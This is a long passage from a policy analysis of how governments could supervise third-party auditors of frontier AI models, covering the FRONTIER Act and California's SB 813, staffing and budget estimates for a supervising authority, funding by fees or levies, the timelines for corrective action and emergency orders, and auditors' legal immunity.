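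Publishing the failures had some effect. In 2008 Congress ended the Joint Commission's special legal status, which had limited CMS's power over it, as the GAO had recommended. The commission must now apply to CMS for approval like other accreditors. But later disparity rates suggest that publication and the threat of losing approval did not make accreditors reliable.

In 2018 CMS began testing another method, in which state inspectors watch the accreditor's own survey instead of repeating it. This removes the 60-day gap, but people work more carefully when someone is watching. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) found that 7.03 per cent of Medicare patients admitted during unannounced Joint Commission visits died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. If a visit can change how hospital staff treat patients, an official's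 presence could also change how an accreditor inspects. CMS proposed in 2024 to use both methods, which seems right, since officials can judge an inspector's ability by watching and use a repeat survey to check the work that inspector does alone.

### Why AI assessments are harder to repeat

A hospital changes little in two months, but an AI system may change a lot, because developers adjust the model, the software around it and the filters that block dangerous requests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A second team may therefore get a different result because the system has changed, even if the first team's work was sound.

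The remedy is to keep a copy of exactly what the auditor tested, including the filters and settings. The developer could store the copy on its own servers, to avoid creating another target for thieves, and give the authority a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The FRONTIER Act's record-keeping rule covers the IVO's report and its supporting materials but does not clearly cover the model, so the Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment and find that the tested version no longer existed.

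Results also depend heavily on method. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably report that it can't do the task, while one who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Better instructions, more computing time or extra software tools can change the result just as much. Both testers may be honest and competent, so the authority has to know each tester's method in detail before it can call either result wrong.

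This makes the back-check calculation less reliable, because it depended on repeat tests always exposing false findings and never contradicting true ones. If a repeat instead exposed a false finding half the time and contradicted a true one 5 per cent of the time, an auditor with no false findings would average about one mismatch in 22 checks, and an auditor with 10 per cent false findings would average about two. The authority could hardly tell them apart. It would have to repeat each test several times, or use the auditor's logs to find out why a result differed.

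Some questions have no agreed answer. The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which nobody can measure the way a state inspector can measure whether a fire door closes. If two IVOs reach opposite conclusions, neither has necessarily made a mistake. The authority could give several teams the same evidence to see how often good assessors disagree. Until it knows that, it has little basis for punishing an auditor over a difference of judgement, though it can still check whether the auditor considered the evidence in its own file.

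### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and his colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, to oversee firms that audit frontier developers. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke auditors' accreditation or hold them to account in other ways. They hope a body outside government could change its methods as fast as the private sector does.

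The paper also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent analysis of audit quality, with the results published. Several of its more than 40 contributors work for organisations that test AI models or promote private auditing, so they have an interest in the market's growth. But the paper does propose rules that would constrain auditors, including limits on developers' ability to shop for a favourable auditor.

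The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how confident a reader can be in their conclusions. At lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the audit's conclusions.

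The levels would help a supervisor decide what to inspect. For an AAL-1 audit, it could check whether the auditor accurately reported what the company provided, but could not fault the auditor for missing a well-hidden lie. For an AAL-2 audit, it could also ask what the auditor did to confirm the company's statements. An auditor could still do an AAL-2 audit badly, because the level describes the kind of audit and not its quality. Companies would be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a grade for their safety.

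The PCAOB's recent history shows the weakness in the proposal, which is that a body outside government is not independent if a government agency can replace its board and cut its budget. An AI version would need protection against both. But after the Supreme Court's recent rulings, Congress could do little to protect its board members from dismissal if the courts treated the body as part of the government. The president would have less control over a private body, but it would have to find other funding, perhaps from the companies its auditors examine.

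### What the FRONTIER Act and California would check

The U.S. House bill gives the Under Secretary some of the tools for supervising auditors but doesn't require the Under Secretary to use them. Under section 5(f), an IVO decides how often to report on a developer, but must report at least every six months. Each report covers the scope, methods, limitations and results of the assessment, along with any corrective action the IVO recommends. The lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.

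Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary can demand extra assessments, which could repeat an IVO's work in full or show whether a developer has carried out corrective action. But the section does not require a different IVO to do them, so an IVO that had missed a danger could end up validating its own findings. The section also does not cover the annual compliance audits, so the Under Secretary could not use it to check the auditors of smaller developers.

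Under section 5(i) of the bill, an IVO that determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds has seven days to submit a new report. The finding stands until the IVO notices that it is wrong, and the IVO may be slow to check. Brundage and colleagues would instead have findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail.

California's SB 813 gives the state much less information. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, each IVO reports yearly to the legislature and the Government Operations Agency on its methods, funding and governance, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The report need not include any audit results, so the state might never learn that an IVO had approved every model it examined.

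| | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act bill | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises auditors | Non-profit with government-approved standards | Under Secretary | Government Operations Agency |
| Regular reporting | Periodic audits, with continuous monitoring between them | At least every six months | Yearly |
| Results of audits | Full report to the company, and to regulators in some cases | Full report to the Under Secretary | Not required |
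| Repeating an auditor's work | Outside analysis of audit quality | On demand, with no routine sample | No provision |
| Outdated findings | Lapse automatically | IVO must report within seven days of its determination | No provision |

Neither measure requires the supervisor to inspect a regular sample of audit files. The Under Secretary could add this requirement without a new Act, because section 3(c) calls for regulations on the oversight of IVOs. The rules could require a yearly inspection of a random sample of every IVO's files, require IVOs to preserve the tested version of each model, and bar an IVO from repeating its own assessment. California's agency could ask for access to files in its application requirements, but an IVO might object that the law gives the agency no such power once it has designated the firm.

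## Staffing and funding the supervising authority

An authority that inspects audit files and repeats tests needs staff who could have done the audits themselves, and enough money to keep them. So far governments have mostly built offices that test AI models rather than supervise auditors, so legislatures have little experience in judging how big a supervising authority should be.

### Permanent staff and hired help

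The work draws on five skills. An authority can buy in some of each, but not all of any.

| Skill | Work for permanent staff | Work that outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Choosing which results to repeat and judging a tester's methods | Extra testing at busy times, and rare specialisms such as virology |
| Security | Protecting developers' secrets and approving test environments | Trying to break into the authority's own systems |
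| Audit method | Inspecting files and comparing auditors with one another | Training, or a single large review |
| Law | Writing rules and deciding on licences | Arguing cases in court |
| Investigation | Interviewing witnesses and deciding when to open a case | Recovering deleted files |

The permanent staff should include everyone who makes decisions, and enough evaluators to tell whether a contractor has done good work. Contractors are also likely to have conflicts of interest, because the few firms able to test frontier models will mostly want to become IVOs or sell services to developers. A contractor that checked an auditor's work would often be judging a rival or a future client.

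Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026, before they wrote the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, before an outside contractor, consultant or fellow did AI work for a federal agency, that person and the head of the agency would both have had to certify that the work included no "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only officials may take. The rule is sensible, but it offers little protection if the official who signs the decision cannot follow the contractor's reasoning.

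Investigators are the easiest of the five to forget. Someone skilled at getting a model to misbehave may never have taken a witness statement or kept evidence in a form a court would accept. An AI authority could borrow investigators from a financial regulator for its first cases while it trained its own.

### An estimate of the workload

Nobody has yet supervised an IVO, so any estimate of the staff needed depends on assumptions. Suppose that six developers are large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act bill, that each developer's IVO reports twice a year (the legal minimum), and that reviewing a report and its supporting file takes 60 person-days. Suppose also that the authority repeats three assessments a year, at 200 person-days each. The total is 1,320 person-days a year. After holidays, leave, training and meetings, one employee has about 190 days a year for such work, so the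 authority would need seven full-time specialists.

The other regular duties nearly double the figure. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires every large developer to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

| Task | Assumption | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing IVO reports | 6 developers × 2 reports × 60 days | 720 |
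| Repeating assessments | 3 assessments × 200 days | 600 |
| Inspecting other audit files at random | 4 IVOs × 60 days | 240 |
| Judging licence applications | 5 applications × 80 days | 400 |
| Reading quarterly risk summaries | 10 large developers × 4 summaries × 5 days | 200 |
| Following up safety incidents | 12 incidents × 30 days | 360 |
| Total | | 2,520 |

This makes 13 specialists, not counting the people who write the rules, manage the office, run its secure computers and answer questions from Congress. A dozen of these other staff would bring the total to about 25. Assuming $300,000 each for pay, benefits and premises, they would cost $7.5 million a year, excluding computing time for the authority's tests.

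The Under Secretary could save 600 of these days by ordering IVOs to do the repeat assessments under section 5(h). The office would then need 10 specialists instead of 13, but fewer of them would have recent experience of testing a frontier model. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in other industries learned from close contact with companies' information before delegating more of the work.

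Annual totals also don't show busy periods. Developers that were already very large would all have to retain an IVO by the same date, so their reports might arrive together every six months. Six reports at once would occupy seven specialists for more than ten weeks, and a serious warning in the last report might go unread all that time. The Under Secretary could avoid this by staggering the due dates, or by having someone read every summary in the week it arrives.

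A team of seven is also vulnerable to departures. If each specialist has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all seven stay is 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent. With five skills to cover, the team would depend on a single person for some skills.

### Budgets and pay

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would be an obvious place to put this work, but its whole budget is not much larger than the cost of those 25 people. FedScoop reports that Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The lawmakers' statement on the spending act, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI and "no less than" $55 million for AI research at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

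Other published figures are higher. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan to the centre from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the June draft also gives $15 million but calls the full amount an appropriation, which overstates what Congress voted.

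IFP also estimated the cost of CAISI's existing tasks, including staff, computing and programmes. It put a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, at $26 million a year. Supervising IVOs would presumably add to that cost. In April, members of the House asked the appropriations committees to fund NIST's AI work in full (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

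The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister and is not an arm's-length body. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, reports that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate the 2025 money would last more than three and a half years, which makes hiring much easier. In 2025 the institute reported having more than 100 technical staff, and most of its job offers paid between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

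Those salaries are well below what a frontier developer pays. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. They don't isolate the reason, but early access to unreleased models and a large group of capable colleagues probably help. That access is insecure because the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. If developers withdrew it, the institute might also find it harder to keep its staff.

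In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. That figure includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the number who can examine a frontier model is much smaller. In 2024 the Commission advertised contract jobs for technology specialists on the ordinary EU pay scale, which has no special rate for AI researchers. New York's AI office has no comparable record because its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

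In the United States, the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, stops a little below $200,000 a year. That is a good salary for a lawyer or an auditor in most of the country, but a model evaluator could earn several times as much at a developer. If the supervising authority were allowed to pay perhaps ten people above the scale, it would solve most of this problem without raising pay across the office.

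### CAISI's leadership in 2026

CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the post in April, within days of his appointment. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

Chris Fall took over about a week later. He had spent most of his career in government science, including at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research, and three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists no posts at an AI company. Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary.

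Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director. He was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had been running NIST for only three weeks. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but by 8 November it had not, and Raman was still doing both jobs.

By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had less control over its senior staff. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a report based on The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to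 help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns left.

There is an argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and ABC News reports that some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. But if the centre supervised auditors, a developer unhappy with a finding could complain to the officials who direct its staff. It would also be hard to say who was responsible if the centre missed something, with an acting director at NIST, a Secretary at Commerce and two managers in the White House. The halt to the centre's publications, which the White House has never publicly explained, is an example of this difficulty.

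### Experts who have worked for the companies

MeriTalk's account does not make clear whether the White House thought Burns had a conflict of interest or simply disliked his former employer. Any AI authority will face conflicts of interest, because few organisations have frontier models to test, and so most people who are good at testing them learned to do it at a developer. An authority that refused to hire any of them would be independent, but it might not notice a poor audit.

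Evidence from other agencies suggests that the jobs officials hope to get next affect how strictly they supervise. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder than their colleagues had, perhaps to show off their skill. However, those who went to firms in Washington showed signs of leniency. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners, by contrast, granted more patents to the companies that later hired them, and to other firms that might have done so.

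AI supervision looks more like the second case. A lawyer known to be tough can use that reputation to get work at many firms, but a model evaluator has only a handful of rich potential employers, and they are the companies whose audits the authority is checking. This evidence suggests that the jobs officials take after leaving the authority deserve at least as much attention as the jobs they held before joining, though Burns lost his post over his previous employment.

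American law already has some rules on conflicts of interest. Federal employees normally stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, and they may not work on matters that affect shares they own. After leaving, they may not lobby the government on cases they handled, but most can take a job with the company involved. The rules are stricter for senior examiners at federal banking agencies, who may not work for a bank within a year of examining it.

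An AI authority could apply the examiners' rule to everyone who reviews audits, and cover jobs at IVOs as well as at developers. Reviewers would then have no reason to go easy on anyone they hoped to work for the following year. The rule would put some candidates off, so the authority might pay departing staff for some or all of the year they have to wait. With seven specialists, 20 per cent turnover and salaries of $200,000, paying leavers for the full year would cost about $280,000 annually, a small price for removing that incentive.

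A supervising authority could hire former employees of AI developers if they sold any shares and did no work on their old company for, say, two years. Recusal only works if someone else on staff has the same skill. If an authority had only two evaluators and both had recently left OpenAI, nobody could check an audit of OpenAI's models, since the lawyers and accountants could not do it. The authority should therefore hire evaluators from different companies, and also recruit and train some from universities, national laboratories and the security services.

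The rules should be public and apply to every developer equally. Candidates can then decide whether to seek the job knowing, for example, that two years at Anthropic means recusal from Anthropic's audits. They will probably stay in industry if they have seen a director removed within days with no published rule behind the decision.

### An office created in a definition

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have dealt with several of these shortages. It put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also have charged fees to IVOs and large developers, and paid critical technical experts more than the GS scale allows. The money would also have had to cover standards, model testing and other tasks, but even a tenth of it would have paid for the 25 people estimated above.

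The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later and gave the job instead to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 2(21), in the bill's list of definitions, the Under Secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". Critics object that the bill creates a powerful office with no budget, no hiring powers and hardly any fees.

The text supports them on most points. Sections 2 to 7, which set out nearly all the Under Secretary's duties, do not establish an office, authorise spending, allow higher pay or mention CAISI. The only fee covers the cost of registering developers, which is a small part of the work.

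Congress can fund the office without authorising a sum. An authorisation is only permission to spend, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate law. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress but has received funds every year. The Under Secretary's office could be funded in the same way, and the Secretary could lend it staff from CAISI. But the office would then compete for money each year with everything else the department does, and it could not offer its evaluators unusual pay.

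The president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but this under secretary would need neither step. That would save months at the start. It would also let a Commerce Secretary replace the country's chief supervisor of AI auditors as abruptly as CAISI lost Burns, and senators would have no public hearing at which to ask the next candidate about ties to the industry.

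The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue rules on developers' safety frameworks, on the licensing and oversight of IVOs, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks would be due by the same date. The bill requires the ordinary federal rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and responds to them. The White House can also review a significant rule for up to 90 days as a proposal and up to 90 days again in its final form.

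If the public had 60 days to comment and the White House took only half its permitted time on each review, those steps would take 150 of the 180 days. The Under Secretary would have 30 days left to hire staff, draft the rules and answer the comments. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and a delay here would postpone everything else, since no IVO can get a licence until the licensing rules exist. A legislature could avoid this by funding the office first and starting the 180 days once the office had hired a minimum number of specialists.

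Most proposed amendments to the bill address weaknesses other than staffing and funding. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules after the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of AI Security in Trahan's November outline would address the complaint that the Under Secretary has no office. Lau and colleagues describe changes that would give the office more work, including wider incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, but they mention no extra money.

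Funding for CAISI is in a separate bill, Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously. According to FedScoop, Obernolte believes CAISI will need "closer to $100 million a year". If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced without H.R. 9363, the Under Secretary would have to supervise auditors with no dedicated funding. H.R. 9363 on its own would increase CAISI's funding but create no auditors for it to supervise.

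### California's task without a budget

California also assigned the supervisory work without an appropriation. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission under the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), compare their standards, keep a public register and report to the legislature every two years. The final law gave the job to the agency itself.

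The legislature never had a useful estimate of the cost. The Senate's January analysis, available through GovBuddy, repeats the appropriations committee's warning of "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the state's Department of Justice for designating auditors. An earlier version of the bill gave the department that task, but by January the bill had moved it to the commission, and the analysis gives no figure for the commission's costs.

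An existing agency already has offices, lawyers and a payroll, and a small voluntary scheme may not justify a new commission. But the Government Operations Agency mainly oversees the state's own administration, such as its purchasing, buildings and technology, so it would have to find or hire people who can judge a method for testing frontier models. California's financial year starts in July, so the 2027–28 budget is probably the last that could pay for specialists in time to write the IVO criteria, which are due by 1 January 2028. Three specialists, at the $300,000 each assumed above, would cost only $900,000 a year.

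### Appropriations, fees and levies

An appropriation, which comes from general taxation, keeps the authority financially independent of the companies and lets legislators ask each year what the money achieved. It also lets them leave the authority without enough money to do its work, without repealing any law. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests became far more capable. OpenAI now supports CAISI and has asked policymakers to give the center more money. This is welcome, but a supervisor's budget shouldn't have to depend on a developer's lobbying.

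Industry fees can also fund a supervising authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, must by law recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. It charges roughly $300 an hour to review an application or inspect a site. It also charges an annual fee of around $5 million per operating reactor towards its general costs.

The nuclear industry funds the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission through fees, but Congress decides every year how much the commission may spend. This protects the commission from the companies more than from politicians. Companies can also lobby over the fees. When reactors closed, the owners of the remaining reactors faced a larger share of the bill, and a 2019 Act capped the annual fee. A 2024 Act cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors, who had complained that fees discouraged new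 designs.

Hourly fees would suit an AI authority less well. If judging an IVO's application took 80 days, as in the estimate, the charge at $300 an hour would be $192,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but the fee might deter a small non-profit with excellent testers, and the country needs more IVOs. The authority would also earn more by working slowly. Charging applicants little or nothing and recovering the cost from developers would be better.

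Developers could easily afford an annual levy. If the authority cost $20 million a year, including computing, and six very large developers split the cost equally, each would pay $3.3 million. That is about 0.1 per cent of the minimum average annual AI spending that puts a company in the bill's top tier. The weakness is the small number of payers. If two of the six merged, the five remaining companies would each pay a fifth more and would share an interest in asking Congress to shrink the authority.

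The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision, but it caps each company's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Several AI developers have lost billions of dollars while building the models that most need supervision, so a levy based on profits might collect the least from them. A levy based on AI spending or computing power would avoid this problem, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds already require developers to measure both.

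A legislature can also let the authority draw its money without an annual vote. The US Supreme Court upheld such an arrangement in 2024 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes its funding from the Federal Reserve up to a limit set by statute. This arrangement helps protect an authority from yearly budget disputes, but a legislative majority can still lower the limit, as Congress did in 2025 when it cut the bureau's by almost half.

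A levy would not cover the authority's start-up. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not register and pay their first fee until at least a year after enactment, about six months after the main rules were due. Even with a broader fee, Congress would have to appropriate the first year's money or let the authority borrow against future fees. Otherwise the authority would be short of staff while it wrote the licensing rules and judged its first applicants. Companies suffer from such shortages too. An early lack of specialists at Britain's Building Safety Regulator held up high-rise projects.

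## Turning findings into action against developers and auditors

Even an authority with enough staff to study an auditor's report on the day it arrives needs the power to act on it. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an ordinary adverse finding leads to a 30-day exchange of letters and reports. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict the model.

### An adverse finding, day by day

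Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer's new model gives real help with serious cyberattacks in 3 per cent of attempts, despite its filters. The IVO concludes that the safeguards are inadequate. It recommends that the developer switch off the model's ability to run code on its own until the filters improve, which the developer expects to cost $200 million in lost sales. (The case is invented.)

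Section 5(g) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the timetable, counted from the day the developer receives the report.

| By day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer | The IVO, on what is wrong and how to fix it |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | The developer, on whether to accept the advice |
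| 21 | The IVO tells the developer whether those actions are adequate | The IVO |
| 30 | The developer reports to the Under Secretary | The Under Secretary, on whether to order another assessment |

The IVO sends its opinion only to the developer, so the Under Secretary may not see it until day 30. The developer's report must contain its safety framework, the IVO's contact details, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion, but it need not include the developer's own account of what it will do. Section 5(p) penalises a material misrepresentation in this report, but not in what the developer told the IVO on day 14. The Under Secretary could fix this with a regulation requiring developers to repeat each promise in the report, with a date for keeping it.

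Section 5(i) sets a quicker timetable for problems that arise between regular reports. Once the IVO has sent a supplemental report, the developer has seven days to reply, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion. The developer must send that opinion and its own response to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The IVO must also use this procedure if it determines that a statement in the developer's last report to the Under Secretary is no longer accurate. If a developer promised a fix in that report and later abandoned it, the change could therefore trigger a new report.

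### A developer that refuses

In the example, the developer writes on day 14 that it will leave the model as it is, and on day 21 the IVO calls this inadequate. By day 30 the developer has forwarded that opinion to the Under Secretary and published a redacted copy of the original report, which is everything section 5 clearly requires it to do.

Section 5(p) sets a daily penalty of up to $1 million for developers that fail to retain an IVO, give it access, obtain an extra assessment on demand, or send and publish reports on time. A developer that sent its day-30 report a week late could owe up to $7 million. The penalty does not cover refusing a corrective action, so a developer that sent the report on time could reject every recommendation without owing anything.

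The rest of the bill does little to change this. Section 4(a) requires a developer to comply with its own framework, with a similar penalty, so the developer could not refuse a fix it had already promised there. But the IVO has to judge whether the framework is good enough, and its most important recommendations will often go beyond what the framework contains. An extra assessment under section 5(h) would only produce another report, whose recommendations the developer could also refuse.

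The bill probably does not require developers to carry out corrective actions, though a government lawyer could use two phrases to argue that it does. Section 5(b) mentions "corrective action obligations" under section 5, and section 3(c)(4) calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But no provision in section 5 creates that duty, and section 3(c)(4) belongs to a list of rules about IVOs, so it more likely concerns an IVO's own faults. A court would probably want clearer wording before it let the government collect $1 million a day.

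The Under Secretary's best option may be to use the section 3(b) power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Every framework could be required to include a commitment to carry out the IVO's recommendations by a set date, unless the Under Secretary accepts the developer's reasons for doing something else. Breaking that commitment would then breach section 4(a). Because an official would make the final decision, the rule would also be less open to the constitutional objection that a private body was giving orders. Developers would still complain that the Under Secretary had created a power that Congress left out.

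Refusal is somewhat risky for a developer even without a fine. The published report may embarrass the company, and anyone the model later harms could cite the ignored warning as evidence of negligence, since the bill gives developers no immunity from lawsuits. But a developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month may well accept those risks.

### The emergency route

The government's powers are much stronger if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer such a risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of identifying it. An order under section 8 can cover the model's development, its use inside the company, and its release. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

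The Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, and it can be narrow. In the example, it could forbid the developer to let the model run code unless specified filters were in place, which would turn the IVO's advice into a legal duty. A person who wilfully defied the order could go to prison for up to ten years, as well as facing the daily civil penalty.

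The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. If the developer requested a hearing on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31 and the order would lapse by day 38.

Before then, the Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times on new findings. Once the risk has passed, the Secretary must lift the order. A federal court in Washington can review a final order, but before then courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

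A missed deadline could leave the government unable to act. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the department were still gathering evidence on day 45, the developer could resume, and the Secretary could not stop it until the facts materially changed. Section 8(l) also bars everyone else in the federal government, including the president, from restricting the model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could reduce this danger by allowing one extension of perhaps 30 days if the developer had withheld evidence.

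### If the Secretary does nothing

Under Section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an order. The bill sets no deadline for answering a referral and does not require the Secretary to give reasons, so a Secretary who disagreed with the IVO, or did not want to upset a company that the president favoured, could leave the referral unanswered. Courts could do little about this, because they can generally order a federal agency to act only where the law requires it to.

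*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the IVO's referral is the only mandatory route to an emergency order and covers roughly five companies. The Secretary could also restrict a smaller developer's model, but that developer would report incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on.

An IVO that got no answer would have few other options. It may refer breaches of section 5 to the federal Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general, but running a dangerous model is not in itself a breach. The participating states appear entitled to copies of its emergency referrals, so the warning should at least reach someone outside the Commerce Department. A state could try a law of general application, such as public nuisance, which the bill leaves in place. An employee of the developer could confirm the danger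 to the Under Secretary in confidence, but might lose their job for it. According to the same commentary, the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their June draft.

A modest amendment would require the Secretary to answer each referral within, say, five days and to give written reasons for refusing to act. The Secretary could still refuse, but there would be a record of who decided and why.

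### Between a warning and an emergency

The government therefore has no clear power to make a developer fix a serious problem until somebody judges it an emergency. Fathom wants Congress to close this gap by giving the government tools to act "upstream". But King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for having the Commerce Department intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

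The size of the gap depends on what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today counts as imminent even if the harm might be years away, so the IVO in the example might have to refer the cyberattack problem within 72 hours. But this reading would make most serious findings emergencies and leave the 30-day timetable with little purpose, so a court may well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

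This uncertainty can give an IVO a reason to misstate the danger. If it calls the risk imminent, its client may lose a product and look for another auditor, so an IVO worried about its income has a reason to play the danger down. But the client can ignore the IVO's advice unless the IVO calls the risk imminent, which gives an IVO determined to see the problem fixed a reason to exaggerate.

An intermediate power would ease this pressure. After day 30, the Under Secretary could have ten days to accept the developer's plan or order specific corrective action by a set date. The developer could appeal quickly, and would pay a daily penalty if it disobeyed. Officials may understand the model less well than the developer or the IVO does, so a bad order could delay a useful product without making it safer. That risk is a good reason to require written findings and a fast appeal, but not a strong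 reason to leave the government with no power.

Trahan's November outline would create a power like this, but without the bill text nobody outside her office can tell how quickly officials could act or what evidence they would need.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill would not fill the gap, because it applies after an incident, excludes incidents during structured testing, and covers only systems that companies offer to others. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, the two departments might also dispute who was in charge, because Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act prevents any other law from authorising federal action on the same ground unless that law expressly refers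 to it.

### Suing the auditor

All of this depends on the IVO finding the danger and reporting it. If it missed the danger and a catastrophe followed, section 5(q) would protect it from nearly all lawsuits over the losses, including those brought by victims and investors, and probably those brought by the developer.

The bill's one exception covers wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. To use it, victims or their families would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO acted for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very high risk. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, whatever the result. Victims could not demand its documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss, so they would have to make a credible allegation about its intentions without seeing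 its files. Because the exception is limited to death and serious injury, a bank that lost $3 billion could recover nothing, even if the IVO had taken a bribe to hide the flaw. Prosecutors could still charge the people involved.

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other treatments in public health emergencies. That law also provides for a fund to compensate people who suffer serious injuries, but the bill has no such fund.

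A calculation shows why firms might refuse to audit frontier models without this protection. Take the auditor from an earlier example, which had three clients and made $3 million a year. Suppose that each client has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing a $1 billion loss for which a court would blame the auditor. The expected cost is

3 clients × 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $3 million a year,

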